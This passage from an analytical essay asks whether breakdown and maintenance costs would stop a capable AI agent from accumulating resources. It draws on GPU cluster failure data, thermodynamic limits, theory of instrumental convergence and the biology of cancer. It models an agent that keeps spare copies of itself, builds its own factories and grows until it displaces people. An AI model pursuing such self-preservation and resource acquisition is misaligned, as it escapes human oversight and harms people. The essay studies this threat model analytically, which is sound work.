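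Newer figures come from clusters of very different sizes. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of 504 recent Nvidia chips, of which 480 trained a model at any one time. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) follows 128 second-hand GPUs of an older type for a year. Dividing the hours of GPU use by the number of interruptions gives a rough comparison:

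| Cluster | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Years per interruption for one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 51,000 | 5.8 |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 9.5 |
| Lablup | 480 | 27,000 | 3.1 |
| DumpsterCluster | 128 | 19,000 | 2.2 |

The operators did not all count the same things, so the differences between rows say little about which hardware is best. (The figure for the later Meta run assumes eight GPUs per server.)

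An interruption also doesn't mean a part has worn out. Only 8 of the 58 incidents in the second-hand cluster required a new part, and only one of those was a GPU. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in one set of runs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Other operators need more repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the faults needed attention from the manufacturer.

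The main causes of interruptions change as engineers fix them. Faulty GPU calculations used to be the main cause at Meta, but they accounted for only 7.4% of the 678 interruptions in the later run. Memory faults caused the most, at 22.9%. By contrast, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) reports that GPU memory on a university supercomputer was over thirty times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta introduced chips from a new supplier, AMD, and its engineers more than halved the rate of training failures from its peak by fixing faults that appeared only at scale.

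A few bad machines often cause much of the disruption. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. An agent that quickly finds and removes such machines can make the rest much more dependable. Predicting failures is harder. One of Lablup's GPUs showed a kind of warning sign before it disappeared from the system, replacing 254 faulty memory rows with spares at an accelerating pace. But when Lablup's analysts compared 751 measurements across ten other failures, they found no single one that reliably predicted failure.

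### Errors that raise no alarm

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong answers, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), it usually comes from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

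Training spreads these errors because the chips combine their results at every step. One wrong number can enter the update that all of them apply, whereas a majority vote would have thrown it out. In Meta's later run, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 of the model's two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns) had suddenly jumped above ten million.

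Standard diagnostic tools miss many of these chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's tool found only 70% of them at ByteDance. Both companies therefore run calculations with known or repeatable answers on their servers and look for wrong or inconsistent results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes recalculating the latest training step whenever an update looks suspicious. This worked in the paper's experiments, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

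### Why larger clusters stop more often

If every chip has to work at once, the average time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of chips. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this pattern on Meta jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs and projected 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes at 131,072. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-GPU cluster lasted five years on average, the first failure would still come within half an hour.

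Real clusters can fail more often than a constant failure rate per GPU would predict. At the per-GPU rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU run, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have one interruption every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes. Failure rates also vary over time. On one cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days in a single year, partly because of a software bug and a few bad network links.

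### Checkpoints and spare machines

Operators limit the damage with *checkpoints*, saved copies of the full state of a training run. After an interruption, the cluster loads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. Suppose saving takes time δ, the cluster saves once every T, and interruptions come every M on average. The share of time lost is then about

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because an interruption comes halfway between checkpoints on average. The loss is smallest when

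T = √(2δM)

and it then equals √(2δ/M). In Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and abnormal stops came every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes, with a loss of 1.3%. For most of the run, the operators saved only every two and a quarter hours and still lost just 2.2%.

Each restart takes time too. The next table uses assumed values of one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, 18 seconds per save and ten minutes per restart.

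| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 14% | 33% |

The share of time lost to saving progress and repeating work grows with the square root of the cluster's size, while the share lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to it. A cluster of a million GPUs would be interrupted every three minutes, so most restarts would fail before they finished.

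ByteDance has reduced both kinds of loss. Its system saves a checkpoint in the memory of other machines at every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It also keeps a few spare machines switched on, tested and ready to join. It keeps four for a job on 1,024 machines, enough to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time. Cui estimates that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity, or about a quarter of that if each machine were available 99.9% of the time. ByteDance needs so few spares partly because it refills its reserve as soon as it uses one.

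With these measures, a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Meta's 32,000-GPU run achieved 95% to 97%. *ReviveMoE* mentions that dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. Engineers have therefore greatly reduced the losses while building much larger clusters.

Better checkpoints are no longer enough at 100,000 GPUs, where Meta's system would stop for ten minutes out of every 18, leaving 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues removed the need for every GPU to work at the same time by dividing the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 soon continue without it, and the failed group later copies the current state from one of them. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing and restoring a group stopped the whole cluster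 for about three minutes. They calculate that this design would raise effective training time to 80%, though they were able to run only one short test at that size.

### The energy needed to undo an error

Replacing chips is an engineering problem, and engineers can keep making progress on it. The energy needed to erase information has a lower limit that no design can beat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release at least

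kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers the entropy of the memory, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

This gives an upper bound on how much energy thermodynamics demands for keeping data intact. Take the earlier scheme that stores five copies of a petabyte and votes on every bit once a day. Suppose it erases and rewrites all 4 × 10¹⁶ bits each time, including the correct ones. At Landauer's limit, this takes

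4 × 10¹⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴ joules a day

The total over a billion years is about 12 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of what an electric car's battery holds. An ideal machine would need far less, because it would only have to erase its record of which bits had flipped.

Real equipment uses far more energy than the thermodynamic limit. Five petabytes fit on 250 disks of 20 terabytes each. If each disk draws 7 watts, together they use about 150 million joules a day, over a trillion times the limit. Speed is a tighter constraint than thermodynamics, since reading a full disk at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, nearly the whole day between votes. If disks last five years, the agent also has to replace 50 a year, or 50 billion over a billion years. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't limit data storage in practice. The agent mainly needs hardware, electricity, cooling and an industry to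 make the replacements.

### Heat, radiation and delay in very large computers

Landauer's limit matters more for extremely dense, fast computers. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, imagines a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, switching 10¹⁵ times a second. If every switch erased a bit, the computer would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

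One way around this is *reversible computing*, in which a machine never discards information and so, in principle, need not release heat. But Sandberg points out that error correction cannot be reversible, because it turns many possible faulty states into one correct state. Reacting to an unpredictable outside world and repairing physical damage also take energy, though he expects these demands to be modest.

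Size makes cooling harder. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a larger sphere runs hotter. If the computer must stay below 600 kelvins and gives off P watts per cubic metre, its radius can be at most

22/P kilometres

A plain spherical machine can be up to 22 kilometres in radius if it produces one watt of heat per cubic metre, but only 22 metres if it produces a thousand. Sandberg notes that a sphere is the worst possible shape for cooling and that pumping coolant to large radiators would allow a much bigger machine. Heat already affects AI clusters slightly. While training Llama 3, Meta saw training throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day because of higher midday temperatures.

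Keeping the computer cold also reduces errors. The chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1, so cooling the machine or raising the barrier makes such errors very rare. Cosmic rays can still flip bits, so a large cold computer also needs shielding.

Sandberg's "Zeus" is a design for a computer made from a shielded ball of diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius and with almost twice the mass of the Earth. It could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits. It runs at 4 kelvins, where it can radiate only 10 billion watts of heat, enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. At that rate, resetting its whole memory once would take about 12 million years. Correcting errors with a daily vote that rewrites every bit takes almost no energy for a petabyte, but it is impossible for Zeus. Zeus would have to prevent most errors and erase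 only the few it found.

Spreading the computer out makes it easier to cool but slower to coordinate. Signals take about 0.03 seconds to travel between typical points in Zeus. Another of Sandberg's designs, a swarm of machines around a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, could erase 30 trillion times as many bits a second, but messages between its distant parts would take 11 minutes on average. An agent can keep adding computers, but past a certain size the whole system cannot be dense, fast and closely coordinated all at once.

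### Spares for journeys without repair

An agent that expands far beyond its home must rely on machines that nobody can reach to repair. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. The main danger to the probes is colliding with dust, which does more damage at higher speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that two probes per galaxy would be enough at 50% or 80% of the speed of light, but about forty would be needed at 99%. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach over 100 million galaxies. If the civilisation had already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, about six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches.

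Spares can make up for failed probes with few extra resources, because a single survivor can build everything else on arrival. Even if only one probe in forty survived, sending 200 to each galaxy would give a better than 99% chance that at least one arrived. This again assumes that the probes fail independently. A shared design flaw could disable them all, and if it appeared only after a million years in space, no test could reveal it in time. The probes would also need full closure, the ability to make all their own parts, which no existing machine has.

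### Whether any system can run forever

The last kind of decay is the exhaustion of usable energy. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply could still support an infinite amount of thought. Landauer's formula suggests why. As the universe expands it cools, and each erased bit takes less energy. If every new era of thinking uses half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many eras use only twice as much as the first:

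1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Dyson found that very cold beings would produce heat faster than they could radiate it, so they would have to hibernate for longer and longer periods. He calculated that a society as complex as humanity today could last forever on roughly the energy the Sun radiates in a few hours.

Such a society would also need a growing memory. Sandberg points out that a system with a fixed number of possible states must eventually repeat itself. Even counting moments takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of time.

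In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach. In *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that this rules out Dyson's plan, because it limits any civilisation to a finite amount of energy. The acceleration also produces a faint radiation that keeps space from cooling below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, so the energy needed to erase a bit never falls below about 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would be enough for about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures. Reversible computing could make the supply last longer, but correcting each error would still use some of it.

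Krauss and Starkman also doubted that hibernation would work in a universe whose expansion did not accelerate, because the alarm clock that wakes the sleepers would use energy and could fail. Dyson later accepted that digital life could not last forever, but he maintained that analogue life, which stores information in continuously varying quantities, could do so if the expansion did not accelerate. Error correction needs discrete states, so even in that universe an agent could live forever only by giving up its best protection against drift.

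In the Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name three limits on an institution that already dominates its world. It could meet a more powerful alien civilisation, run out of accessible resources, or suffer an event that affects the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip" in which cosmic expansion tears all matter apart. They say standard cosmology predicts no such event. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that the matter used to store information may itself be unstable. Some theories predict that protons decay, although experiments have found no sign of it and imply an average lifetime of more than 10³³ years.

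### Which limits come first

In a present-day AI cluster, a chip or cable fails within hours, and much of the hardware has to be replaced within a decade. An agent that depends on human industry faces these limits from the start. Heat becomes a serious problem once the agent builds densely, and delay once it spreads widely, whether that takes years or centuries. The next hard deadline on Earth is the Sun's expansion, which will make the planet uninhabitable within Forethought's span of a few billion years. A capable agent could leave long before then. Small, dim stars will keep shining for trillions of years after that.

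The final exhaustion of energy therefore does not support Neyer's argument for a gentle AGI. If anything, it favours expansion, because an agent that wants to last as long as possible has a reason to collect matter and energy early, while it still can. It also has a reason to save some for when the universe is colder and each joule can erase more bits. At 3 kelvins, the present temperature of deep space, a joule can already erase a hundred times as many bits as at room temperature.

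## What breakage does to the value of further holdings

An agent with a reason to collect matter early still has to decide how much of it is worth keeping. Real acquisitions rarely meet the conditions under which resources are "never detrimental", an assumption Benson-Tilsen and Soares make. If that assumption held, it would always be worth keeping more.

### When more options cannot hurt

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a formal version of the premise. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent can carry out now, Π₂ the set it could carry out with some extra holding, and V(π) the value it expects from plan π. If Π₂ meets the conditions given earlier, so that every old plan is still available, worth as much and no harder to carry out, then

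highest attainable V in Π₂ ≥ highest attainable V in Π₁

An agent that gains further holdings can always fall back on its old best plan, so it cannot do worse, but it may not do better. For example, a second chessboard does not help a program that plays one game at a time.

Upkeep is a lasting problem for these conditions only if the agent cannot get rid of the holding. An agent that could abandon a warehouse of servers would lose only what it had spent on it. Some holdings cannot be safely abandoned. A nuclear reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces nearly 200 megawatts just after it shuts down and more than 10 megawatts after a day, because its fuel is radioactive. Someone has to keep cooling that fuel for years.

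A neglected holding can also damage its neighbours. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American one, Iridium 33. The collision left around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Doubling the number of uncontrolled satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the expected number of collisions among them, because about four times as many pairs could collide.

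Dependence breaks the conditions differently, by removing old plans. Suppose an agent connects its chip factory to a new power station and lets the old one decay. If the new station fails, the agent cannot go back to the old one, so Π₂ no longer contains every plan in Π₁.

A capable agent could foresee many of these problems and decline the acquisition. So an offer can't harm a perfectly informed agent if considering the offer takes no effort. But that doesn't mean the agent should accept every offer.

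Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face a choice in which one option preserves everything the other offers, but he thinks the idealised case can approximate some real ones. He also points out that an agent that would gain from a wider set of options should accept a small enough risk to get it. The possibility of breakage alone is therefore not enough to deter an agent from expanding.

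### What an agent with random goals would choose

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it trivial that power is useful when an agent gives up nothing to get it, since the same is true of birthday candles. Gallow asks instead what a rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as opening a mine and leaving the ore in the ground.

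When there are three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an act is an average of how much the agent desires each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. An average of many random numbers tends to land near the middle, so an act with many possible outcomes is seldom the best choice, or the worst. If the desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's value is proportional to

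√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.32 for one with ten equally likely outcomes. An agent choosing among two acts of the first kind and one of the second would pick each of the certain ones about 37% of the time and the uncertain one 26% of the time.

Opening a mine that might flood, collapse or run dry leaves more to chance than not mining the ore, while keeping good backups leaves less to chance. The preference for certainty can therefore count for or against an acquisition. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and finds no general bias towards gathering them.

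Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but such acts are not always cautious. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Only one of its possible plans takes the safe option at once, and all the others begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

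Counting options can also overstate their value. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most goals favour moves that keep more options open. Thorstad imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the theorem's count, most goals would favour going there. An agent with ten thousand identical warehouses likewise has many ways to arrange its work, but few of the differences matter to it.

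Defenders of the convergence claim reply that acquiring things would cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost is whatever an agent does not want, so nobody can assume that costs are low without knowing its desires. That is right about time, effort and risk in general, but some losses are easier to measure. If repairing a mine takes more steel than its ore can supply, running the mine leaves any agent with less steel, whatever the agent wanted the steel for.

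### An illustration of the best size

How far an agent can usefully expand depends on how quickly its losses grow. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a holding produces 10% of its own size in new units every year and loses 3% to breakage. It grows by 7% a year, so it doubles in about ten years, compared with about seven without breakage. At these rates, a large holding grows by the same percentage as a small one. If the agent cut breakage to 1.5%, the holding would grow by 8.5% a year. If breakage exceeded 10%, the holding would shrink whatever its size.

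This assumes constant returns, so that the hundredth mine is as good as the first. An agent that takes the richest sites first gets less from each new one. If a holding of K units produces 2√K a year and loses 5% of K, its output after losses is highest at 400 units, where it produces 40 and loses 20. Each unit beyond that adds less than it loses. Halving the loss rate raises the best size fourfold, to 1,600 units.

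Coordination can impose a tighter limit. If every part has to keep in step with every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the size. Let the net yield be

0.10K − 0.0001K²

The first term is what the units produce after ordinary breakage, and the second is the cost of coordination. The yield is highest at 500 units:

| Units held | Produced | Lost to coordination | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
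| 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 250 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 750 | 75 | 56.25 | 18.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 144 | −24 |

An agent that looked only at its average return could easily acquire too much. At 600 units the holding still yields 4% on average, but the last hundred units have lowered the total return from 25 to 24.

In general, if each unit yields a and coordinating K units consumes cK², the best size is a/(2c). Halving c doubles the best size to 1,000 units and the yield to 50. Greater capability therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If an agent made c a million times smaller, its best size would be 500 million units. It might run out of accessible resources before reaching that size, in which case the limit would have no practical effect.

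The result depends heavily on how fast coordination overhead is assumed to grow with the size of the holding, K. If overhead grows only as K ln K, slightly faster than the holding itself, and the net yield is 0.10K − 0.01K ln K, the best size is about 8,100 units. Halving the overhead raises the best size to about 178 million units. If overhead grows in strict proportion to size, as it can in a well-designed hierarchy of modules, there is no best size.

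Even under the square law, an agent can escape the limit by dividing its holdings. Ten independent modules of 500 units yield 250 in total, while a single holding of 5,000 would lose 2,000. Growth becomes linear again because each new module adds another 25. But the agent gives up joint action, since no project can use more than 500 units at once and one module's surplus cannot cover another's shortage. Better design can restore some joint action by linking the modules through a few simple connections.

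Modules of 500 are best only if the agent is short of modules. If it is short of resources, it should make them smaller, since 5,000 units in fifty modules of 100 yield 450. But every module needs some minimum equipment and oversight, which limits how small it should be. If these use 4 units a year per module, the best module size is 200 and the total yield is 300. A module that must be fully self-sufficient could need an entire industry.

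The best size in this model is finite but could still be very large, since the units could be servers or continents. Coordination costs might stop an agent from growing before it displaced anyone, or they might not stop it until long after it had displaced people.

### Holdings bought as insurance

An agent might want more holdings to protect the ones it has, even if the new ones yield nothing else. This gives it a reason to acquire a limited number of spares.

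Suppose that each year, each complete copy of an agent's essential holdings has a 10% chance of being lost, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of a shared shock that destroys everything. Suppose also that the agent's activities bring in 100 units a year, where one unit is the yearly upkeep of one copy. The shared shock limits the agent's expected lifetime to about a million years, so it stands to lose about 100 million units.

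The eighth copy reduces the yearly chance of losing everything by nine in 100 million. That is worth about 9 units, well above its upkeep of 1. The ninth copy is worth only 0.9, so the agent should stop at eight.

If the shared shock were a thousand times rarer, the agent could expect to last a thousand times longer and would have more to protect, but it would still want only eleven copies. Beyond that number, common-mode risks dominate, as Sandberg and Armstrong concluded. In the original example, halving the shared risk would be worth about 45 units a year to an agent with eight copies, far more than a ninth copy would be.

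The copies also need managers, which can themselves fail. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent systems that detect and replace lost copies, with a higher system that replaces failed managers. This tree of managers slowly grows taller, but the number of managers also needs to grow only with the logarithm of time, so this oversight does not require a vast holding either.

Insurance matters much more to a small agent. If its activities brought in only ten times the upkeep of one copy, it would still want seven copies, and their upkeep would take up 70% of its income. Such an agent has a strong reason to grow until its spares take up only a small share of its income, but insurance gives it little reason to grow beyond that.

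### Goals that can be nearly satisfied

Whether the remaining risk should stop an agent from acquiring more resources also depends on how much better it could still achieve its goal. In Gallow's example, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

Many goals are less extreme but still have a ceiling. Suppose a chess-playing agent already expects to win 99.99% of its games. More computers can raise its chance of winning by at most one in 10,000. If acquiring and running them carries a one in 5,000 chance of a breakdown that would permanently stop it from playing, it should not acquire them. If the computers were free and harmless, it would still take them, since even a tiny improvement is better than no improvement. For agents like this, breakage can be the reason they stop expanding instead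 of continuing indefinitely.

By contrast, an agent that values its holdings in proportion to their size, and maximises expected value, should accept any gamble that would double its holdings as long as the chance of losing everything is below 50%. If it takes ten such gambles in a row, each with a 40% chance of ruin, it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving them all, but its expected holdings are about six times what it started with. If the value it placed on its holdings grew with their square root instead, it would refuse any doubling that carried more than a 29% chance of ruin.

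Neyer expects the danger of breakdown to make an agent gentle. This is plausible for an agent with a nearly satisfied goal, but an agent with an unlimited goal might see the danger clearly and expand anyway.

Tarsney draws a related distinction between agents that are "easy to please" and "hard to please". Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one is certain to succeed if it rules that one out, and has a 92% chance if it makes one of the others more likely instead. An agent that is content with only one outcome has an 11% chance if it rules out one of the others, and a 25% chance if it makes its preferred outcome more likely. The easily pleased agent therefore has more use for holdings that prevent disasters,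 such as backups, while the hard-to-please agent has more use for holdings that make its preferred outcome more likely.

### Why living bodies leave damage unrepaired

Living things repair only some of their damage. In 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed an explanation, later called the *disposable soma* theory, where the soma is the body apart from its reproductive cells. Repairing cells uses resources that an animal could put into reproduction. As *The hyperfunction theory* (2022) explains the argument, food is limited in the wild, so the best compromise leaves some damage unrepaired and the animal ages. The germline, the reproductive cells that connect one generation to the next, does not age in this way.

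A superintelligent agent that could repair everything would not necessarily do so. If an animal has a 50% chance of being eaten each year, it has only a 3% chance of living five years. Repairs that help only after that benefit few animals, but every animal uses resources on them. An agent has a similar reason not to build a warehouse to last a thousand years on ground that will flood within fifty.

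If repair took fewer resources, an agent would do more of it, but would probably still choose to leave some breakage. It would stop when the next repair would use more resources than it saved.

The evidence for Kirkwood's theory is mixed. *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* (2024) describes the support as limited and questions whether accumulated damage is the main cause of conditions such as heart disease. *Aging* (2016) gives another reason why bodies do not repair themselves fully. Every repair process is imperfect, and there are more kinds of damage than systems to deal with them, so repair would fall short even if the body devoted all its resources to it.

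Extra resources can reduce the damage that remains because repair takes a lot of resources, but if damage remains because no repair system covers everything, the agent needs better methods. One method available to it, but not to an animal, is to scrap a whole machine and build another from a stored design.

### Do large animals break down more?

Cancer provides a natural test of whether size makes a system fragile. It can begin in a single cell, so an animal with more cells should be more likely to get it. If each cell has a probability p of becoming cancerous in a lifetime, an animal with C cells gets cancer with probability

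1 − (1 − p)ᶜ

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, gives an example in which p is one in a million. An animal with 10,000 cells then has a 1% chance of cancer, and one with three million cells has a 95% chance. Real animals do not follow this pattern. People have a thousand times as many cells as mice and live thirty times as long, but do not get vastly more cancer, as Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradoxical indeed*. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who described it in the 1970s.

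In 2025 biologists argued over whether the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed post-mortem records from 263 species and found that larger species get more cancer. Among birds and mammals, their estimate implies that a species a thousand times heavier than another has about 2.4 times as many cancers, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4.6.

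Compton and colleagues replied that such a small increase *is* the paradox, since Peto's point was that cancer should rise roughly in step with the number of cells. Simons reads Butler's data as showing that the cancer rate rises from about 2.5% to 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If the risk per cell were constant, nearly every animal at the top of that range would get cancer. To keep the rate at 7%, each of their cells has to be about a thousand times less likely to turn cancerous than a cell in the smallest animals.

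Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, suggests that both sides can be right. The paradox is false if it means that size has no effect, and true if it means that large animals get less cancer than their size predicts. Lynch compares elephants with their small relatives the rock hyraxes. Both have a cancer rate of about 4.5%, although an elephant weighs some 1,300 times as much and lives about three times as long. In Peto's simple model, risk rises with the sixth power of lifespan, so the difference in lifespan alone should multiply it about a thousandfold. Together the two differences imply that elephants are over a million times less susceptible than the model predicts. (Lynch's own total is ten times higher because of a slip in dividing the weights.)

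The data are too sparse to establish the exact relationship between body size and cancer. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several collections of zoo records. Larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of cancer, and both results had wide margins of error. With fewer than 25 animals examined per species, it is hard to distinguish a true cancer rate of 10% from zero. Still, none of the studies found cancer rising nearly in proportion to the number of cells.

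It is less clear how large animals manage this. One candidate is TP53, a gene that helps damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves. People have one copy in each set of chromosomes. Sulak and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that elephants have 20, and that the number grew as their ancestors became larger. Elephant cells also destroy themselves after less DNA damage than the cells of other mammals.

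African elephants have twenty copies of the TP53 gene, but not all of them are working safeguards against cancer. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that the extra copies evolved to prevent cancer. The full protein has 390 amino acids, but 14 of the 19 extra copies now code for 88 or fewer, and their spread is consistent with random accumulation. However, *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023) describes one extra copy that does trigger cell death.

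Bowhead whales owe their long lives and resistance to cancer partly to unusually good DNA repair, according to Paniagua and Joyce's *Insights into a long life without cancer* (2026). Dujon and colleagues say that defences against cancer use energy and involve trade-offs with other functions, though *How elephants beat cancer* (2016) left open whether the extra TP53 copies have any drawback.

The comparison between species supports Hobson's view that better protection can offset size. Natural selection produced much safer cells without foresight, and a capable agent should be able to improve its parts more deliberately. But species that grew large without good enough defences may have died out, so the survivors do not show that growth is always safe. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (2025) notes that cancer can limit further increases in size.

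The pattern within a species is closer to what Neyer would expect. Larger dogs and taller people tend to get more cancer than smaller members of their species, whose cells have much the same defences. An agent that only builds more of what it already has is like a larger dog, and it would match the elephant only if it redesigned its parts as it grew.

### Aircraft and microchips

Engineers have repeatedly done this. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners became far more complex over the same period, with computers taking over much of the flying.

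The added complexity also created new dangers. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Even so, flying became much safer, largely because investigators studied each accident and airlines applied the lessons to thousands of similar aircraft. A large fleet gives its owner more failures to learn from. But a fleet consists of separate modules, so we can't infer from its safety record that one enormous aircraft would be equally safe.

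Microchips are a better test because each chip has itself become a much larger system. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors have 208 billion. Suppose a chip needs every transistor and must have no more than a 5% chance of failing in a year. Each transistor in the Intel chip could have a yearly failure risk of up to about one in 45,000. For a Blackwell processor, the limit is about one in four trillion, some 90 million times lower.

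Real chip designs do not need every transistor to work. Nvidia's H100 processor has 144 processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so the company can sell chips with a few faulty blocks. Manufacturers have combined this kind of redundancy with more reliable parts, and a chip with tens of millions of times as many parts still lasts for years.

Making parts this reliable takes an ever larger industry. A leading chip factory cost a few million dollars around 1970 and costs more than ten billion today. An agent that wants these parts without depending on people has to own such factories, so the advances that let it manage a larger holding also raise the minimum size at which it can be self-sufficient.
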